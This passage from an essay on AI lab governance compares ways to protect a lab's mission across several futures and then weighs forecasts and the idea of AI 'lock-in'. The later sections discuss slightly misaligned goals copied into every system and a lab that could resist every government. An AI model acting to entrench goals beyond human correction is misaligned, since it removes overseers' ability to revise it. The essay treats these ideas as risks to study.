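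Losing this influence helps the holders of special shares in one way, because a mass resignation can no longer defeat them. But they may act too slowly. Suppose trustees need 60 days to learn of a danger, replace their directors and stop a project. If each generation of models takes a year, they can still stop the next one, but if it takes three weeks, the lab will have finished almost three more generations by then. The charter could shorten this delay by requiring the lab to stop training automatically whenever a model fails a named test, and to restart only after the trustees vote to allow it.

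A yearly inspection would also come too late. Inspectors would need permanent access and AI tools that the lab didn't control. An endowment would help only if its trustees could spend much of it within months. A law would have to be in force already, because legislatures usually need more time to pass one than they would have. Early signs of this future would be a rising share of research led by AI and a shrinking time between generations of models.

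### If companies compete for decades

By 2056, each lab in this future has had several chief executives and sold many rounds of shares. A special share holds up well because new stock doesn't dilute it. Danish foundations have kept control of companies for generations in a similar way. A trust has the same legal power but depends on its trustees. After 30 years of choosing one another, they may think much like the people in the industry they oversee.

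Hiring becomes a better safeguard as growth slows. If a lab grows by 5% a year and loses 10% of its staff annually, about 46% of its employees have at least five years' service. The lab could reserve a vote on the mission for these employees, who would not be a tiny minority. But they have careers and friendships in the industry, so they might vote to protect the lab instead of its purpose.

Inspectors and labs would get used to each other over several decades, and inspection could turn into the kind of paperwork the Australian companies produced. Rotating inspectors and paying them from an endowment would help. The endowment could also pay for critics who don't need the labs' money, though its trustees could drift from the original mission too.

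Public law is especially valuable in this future because it also binds less careful rivals. If every lab has to pay for the same $50 million round of testing, a careful lab loses little ground to its rivals by doing it. A later legislature could weaken the law, so somebody would have to keep defending it. Falling prices and shorter testing periods would be early signs that competition was putting pressure on safety.

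### If governments direct the labs

A government that takes charge of the labs may leave their ownership unchanged. The holders of the special share would still elect the directors, but the directors would have to follow the government's orders. The 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models were a mild example. Trustees and private inspectors might also need security clearances to learn what the labs were building, and the government could refuse to grant them.

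Employees keep some influence because a state can't easily force a researcher to have good ideas. They can resign, or explain a danger to officials who don't understand it. But over time, security vetting would replace the lab's own choice of staff. Endowments are partly protected because the government mainly wants the models, and a fund in a second country would be harder to reach. But past seizures show that a government short of money may want the endowments too.

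The state can change its own laws, but independent courts and legislators can delay it or make it explain itself. Founders who fear this future should campaign early for rules on who may order a lab to remove its safeguards and who must be told. Licensing requirements and government evaluators with the power to stop training would be early signs of state direction. Some of these measures could also serve the founders' purpose, since a government can slow a race that no company can slow alone. State direction always threatens the lab's independence, but it threatens the mission only if the government's aims differ from the founders'.

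### If investment collapses

A lab that has promised to spend more than it earns could go bankrupt within months of a collapse in investment. American bankruptcy courts can approve plans that cancel a company's shares, so a trust whose power comes from a special share could lose that power. An investor rescuing the lab could also insist on cancelling the special share before providing money, and whoever bought the models might have no duty to follow the old charter. Founders could reduce this danger by granting a safety charity a secured claim on the models, which would give it a say in who bought them.

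An endowment would survive a crash in AI shares if it held few of them. Suppose a non-profit spends $5 million a year from a $125 million endowment, and AI shares fall by 80%. If 80% of the endowment is in AI shares, its value drops to $45 million, enough for nine years of spending without further returns. If only 10% is in AI shares, $115 million remains.

People who joined the lab for high pay would leave first, which might make the remaining staff more committed. But the lab would still have to dismiss many of them because it couldn't afford their salaries. Inspectors would have fewer new models to check, but might lose funding from donors whose wealth came from AI.

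If AI progress stalled, existing laws would stay in force, and attorneys general could still defend charitable assets. The greater risk is that politicians and donors would decide the danger had passed. If progress then resumed, there might be few people outside the labs ready to judge it.

An endowed research group could preserve that expertise until work picked up again in the 2040s. Missed payments for computing power and falling rental prices for AI chips would be early signs of a collapse.

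### Are decades the wrong horizon?

If AI takes over AI research within a few years, the most important choices may come before 2032. Planning for 2056 could then distract founders from the only period when they can make a difference.

Recent forecasting errors support this objection. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that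 AI seems to have solved one of the Prize problems in September 2026, although nobody had formally validated the result by late October.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, describes AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), two of the scenario's creators compared it with actual events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, though they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it.

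Evidence from inside the labs is mixed. In September 2026, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Leading a project under supervision is also easier than replacing the people who supervise it.

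Todd's scores are evidence that the decisive period will be short, but they mostly cover benchmarks and revenue. Forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on total employment and economic output by now. A founder therefore has to prepare for both a short period and a long one.

The table shows how the priorities change. It assumes that a lab has a 1% chance of losing its mission each year, plus a 30% chance of losing it in one crisis during the decisive period.

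| Chance of keeping the mission | Decisive period of 5 years | Decisive period of 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 67% | 52% |
| Annual risk halved to 0.5% | 68% | 60% |
| Crisis risk halved to 15% | 81% | 63% |

With these numbers, preparing for the crisis is the better investment over either horizon, but its advantage is much larger over the short one. The lab should fill empty board seats now, decide who can stop training overnight, and rehearse what happens if managers refuse. Slow hiring and careful succession rules can come later.

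Funders would also have to move faster. A foundation that spends 5% of its remaining money each year gives away only about 23% of its initial funds in five years, ignoring investment returns. A donor who considers the two horizons equally likely could put half the money in a fund that must close by 2032 and the rest in an endowment.

Long-term promises would still matter if the decisive period were short, because whoever gained power during it might later change how they use it. Suppose a lab gains a large lead in 2029 and promises to hand control of its systems to a public body in 2035. It would have to keep that promise for six years while holding more power than any company has had before.

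### Could AI hold a goal fixed?

Advanced AI might also make missions far more stable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They don't argue that this is likely or desirable.

One argument for stability is that computers can store a detailed description of a founder's wishes and correct copying errors, whereas human successors misremember or reinterpret those wishes. Suppose a lab keeps three copies of its charter, and each has an independent 1% chance of an error in a given sentence before the next check. Using the version that most copies share reduces the chance of a wrong sentence to about 0.03%, or about 0.001% with five copies.

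Even if a charter is copied perfectly, someone must still apply it. The next premise is that AGI systems could apply it without ageing, retiring or being replaced by people with different values. The institution could store the original systems and consult them if later ones disagreed about what a rule meant. In the earlier example, each generation of the board gives the founding purpose 90% of the weight that the previous generation gave it. Faithful copying would raise that figure to 100%.

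The institution must also be able to defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues imagine one that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to create and protect. An ordinary AI lab is far less secure, because a government can seize its computers. If a lab could resist every government, no one could enforce the laws that protect everyone else against it, and few founders who want to benefit humanity should welcome that.

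The argument depends heavily on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. If training gives a system a slightly wrong goal, every copy has the same flaw, and a vote among the copies won't reveal it. A lab would therefore need to solve much of the problem it was founded to work on before it could safely use AI to protect its mission. METR doubts that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, which suggests that labs can't yet check alignment well enough.

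Holden Karnofsky had earlier called lock-in a weak point in his argument that this could be the most important century. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden and colleagues defended the idea much more fully, but no experiment can test a claim about millions of years.

AI systems perfectly aligned with an organization's original goal could preserve a mistake in it. If AI systems had locked in MIRI's original goal, for example, they would still be trying to speed up the creation of AI smarter than people. Revising a goal legitimately requires someone who can recognize that the founders were wrong and has the power to change it.

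A lab could lock in the procedure for changing its goal instead of the goal itself. For example, its AI systems might accept a revision only after outside experts had published the evidence and two votes, held a year apart, had approved it. But someone could gain control of the experts or the voters, and a year might be too long to wait in an emergency. A safer first step would be a lock that expires after a few years unless people outside the lab renew it.
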